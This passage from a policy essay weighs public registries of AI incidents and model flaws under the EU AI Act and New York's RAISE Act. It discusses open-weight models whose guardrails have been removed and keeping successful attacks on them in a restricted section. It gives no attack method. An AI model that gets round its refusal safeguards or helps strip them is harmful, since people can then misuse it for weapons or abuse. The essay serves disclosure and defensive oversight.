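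Providers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't require providers to make these reports public.

New York's RAISE Act registers companies rather than models. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer must renew its filing at least every two years and can face a penalty of $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. From January 2027, the state must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without naming their contact people. The law doesn't require a list of their models or of known flaws.

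According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must also send the state regulator summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish if they explain what kind of information they removed and why. A start-up choosing a base model could learn something from the published documents, but almost nothing from the list of companies.

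### Missing models and missing details

Like a regulatory sandbox, a voluntary register would attract mostly careful developers. But anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so others can describe it without the developer's cooperation. A model hub could automatically create a basic record for every upload, and outside researchers could add their findings. They may want to do so anonymously, which only 3 of the 12 reporting systems in Longpre and colleagues' survey allowed.

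Incident reports rarely identify the underlying model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the public databases depend on what people publish or volunteer, and lack system details and activity logs. The companies involved reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' sample. The Belgian case was unusual because Chai's founder discussed the model behind the app with a journalist.

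Better forms would help. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template identifies a product by details such as its database number and software version, while researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, would also ask for the model's documentation. A form could include questions about which base model the developer used and whether anyone had modified it, and allow "unknown" as an answer. Start-ups could usually answer both questions, but the victim of an anonymous scammer could not, so these databases will continue to miss much of the harm from modified models.

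### False and dangerous entries

The AI Incident Database accepts reports of "alleged" harm, some of which may be wrong. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that so much harm goes unreported that even a database with some false entries probably understates most kinds of harm. This is a reasonable defence of the totals, but a start-up could still lose customers over a mistaken entry.

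Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake their tool could make, so the tool reports weak matches as unresolved and describes strong ones only as consistent with a shared origin. A flaw database could similarly mark each entry as alleged, confirmed or disputed, and let the developer reply. Flaws in open-weight models are easier to confirm than most incidents, because a second researcher can run the same test on the same file.

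A public list of weakly guarded models could also help people who want to misuse them. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central database of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, and their tool doesn't keep the reports it sends. In software, researchers often wait for a fix before they publish a flaw. Waiting achieves less with open weights, because the original developer can't fix the copies people already have.

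A list of models whose names advertise that they have no guardrails would add little danger, since anyone can find them with a simple search. Ranking models by how useful their answers about weapons were would be much more dangerous. The database could therefore publish each model's name and version, a general description of the problem and a basic refusal test, but show the successful attacks and detailed results only to vetted researchers and authorities.

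The EU already divides a register this way, placing high-risk systems for policing, migration and border control in a non-public section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see (AI Act, Article 49, as reproduced by SpringLex, 2024). Child abuse images need even stricter treatment, because a person who submits one as evidence may be committing a crime. Longpre and colleagues' tool begins with a question about such material and directs anyone reporting it to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

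Restricting access to the database too tightly would keep warnings from careless start-ups, the users who most need them. But these start-ups only need to know that their model may no longer refuse harmful requests and how to check, not which of the most harmful questions it will answer.

### What a database would do in the four cases

The start-up would benefit most from the database, as it would from a sandbox, because a warning about its base model could prompt it to run a test it would otherwise skip.

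A database could describe the hobbyist's model, link it to the original model and alert the hubs that host copies. It probably wouldn't change the hobbyist's behaviour, since the hobbyist already knows that the guardrails have been removed.

The university team would probably register willingly, and could also confirm other people's reports. A public entry could explain the purpose of the team's unguarded model, with the detailed results in the restricted section.

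A foreign laboratory might ignore a registry, but it couldn't stop outsiders from testing weights it had published. Their findings could warn a business in Europe or the United States before it built a product on the model. A purely voluntary database would leave that business free to use the model anyway.
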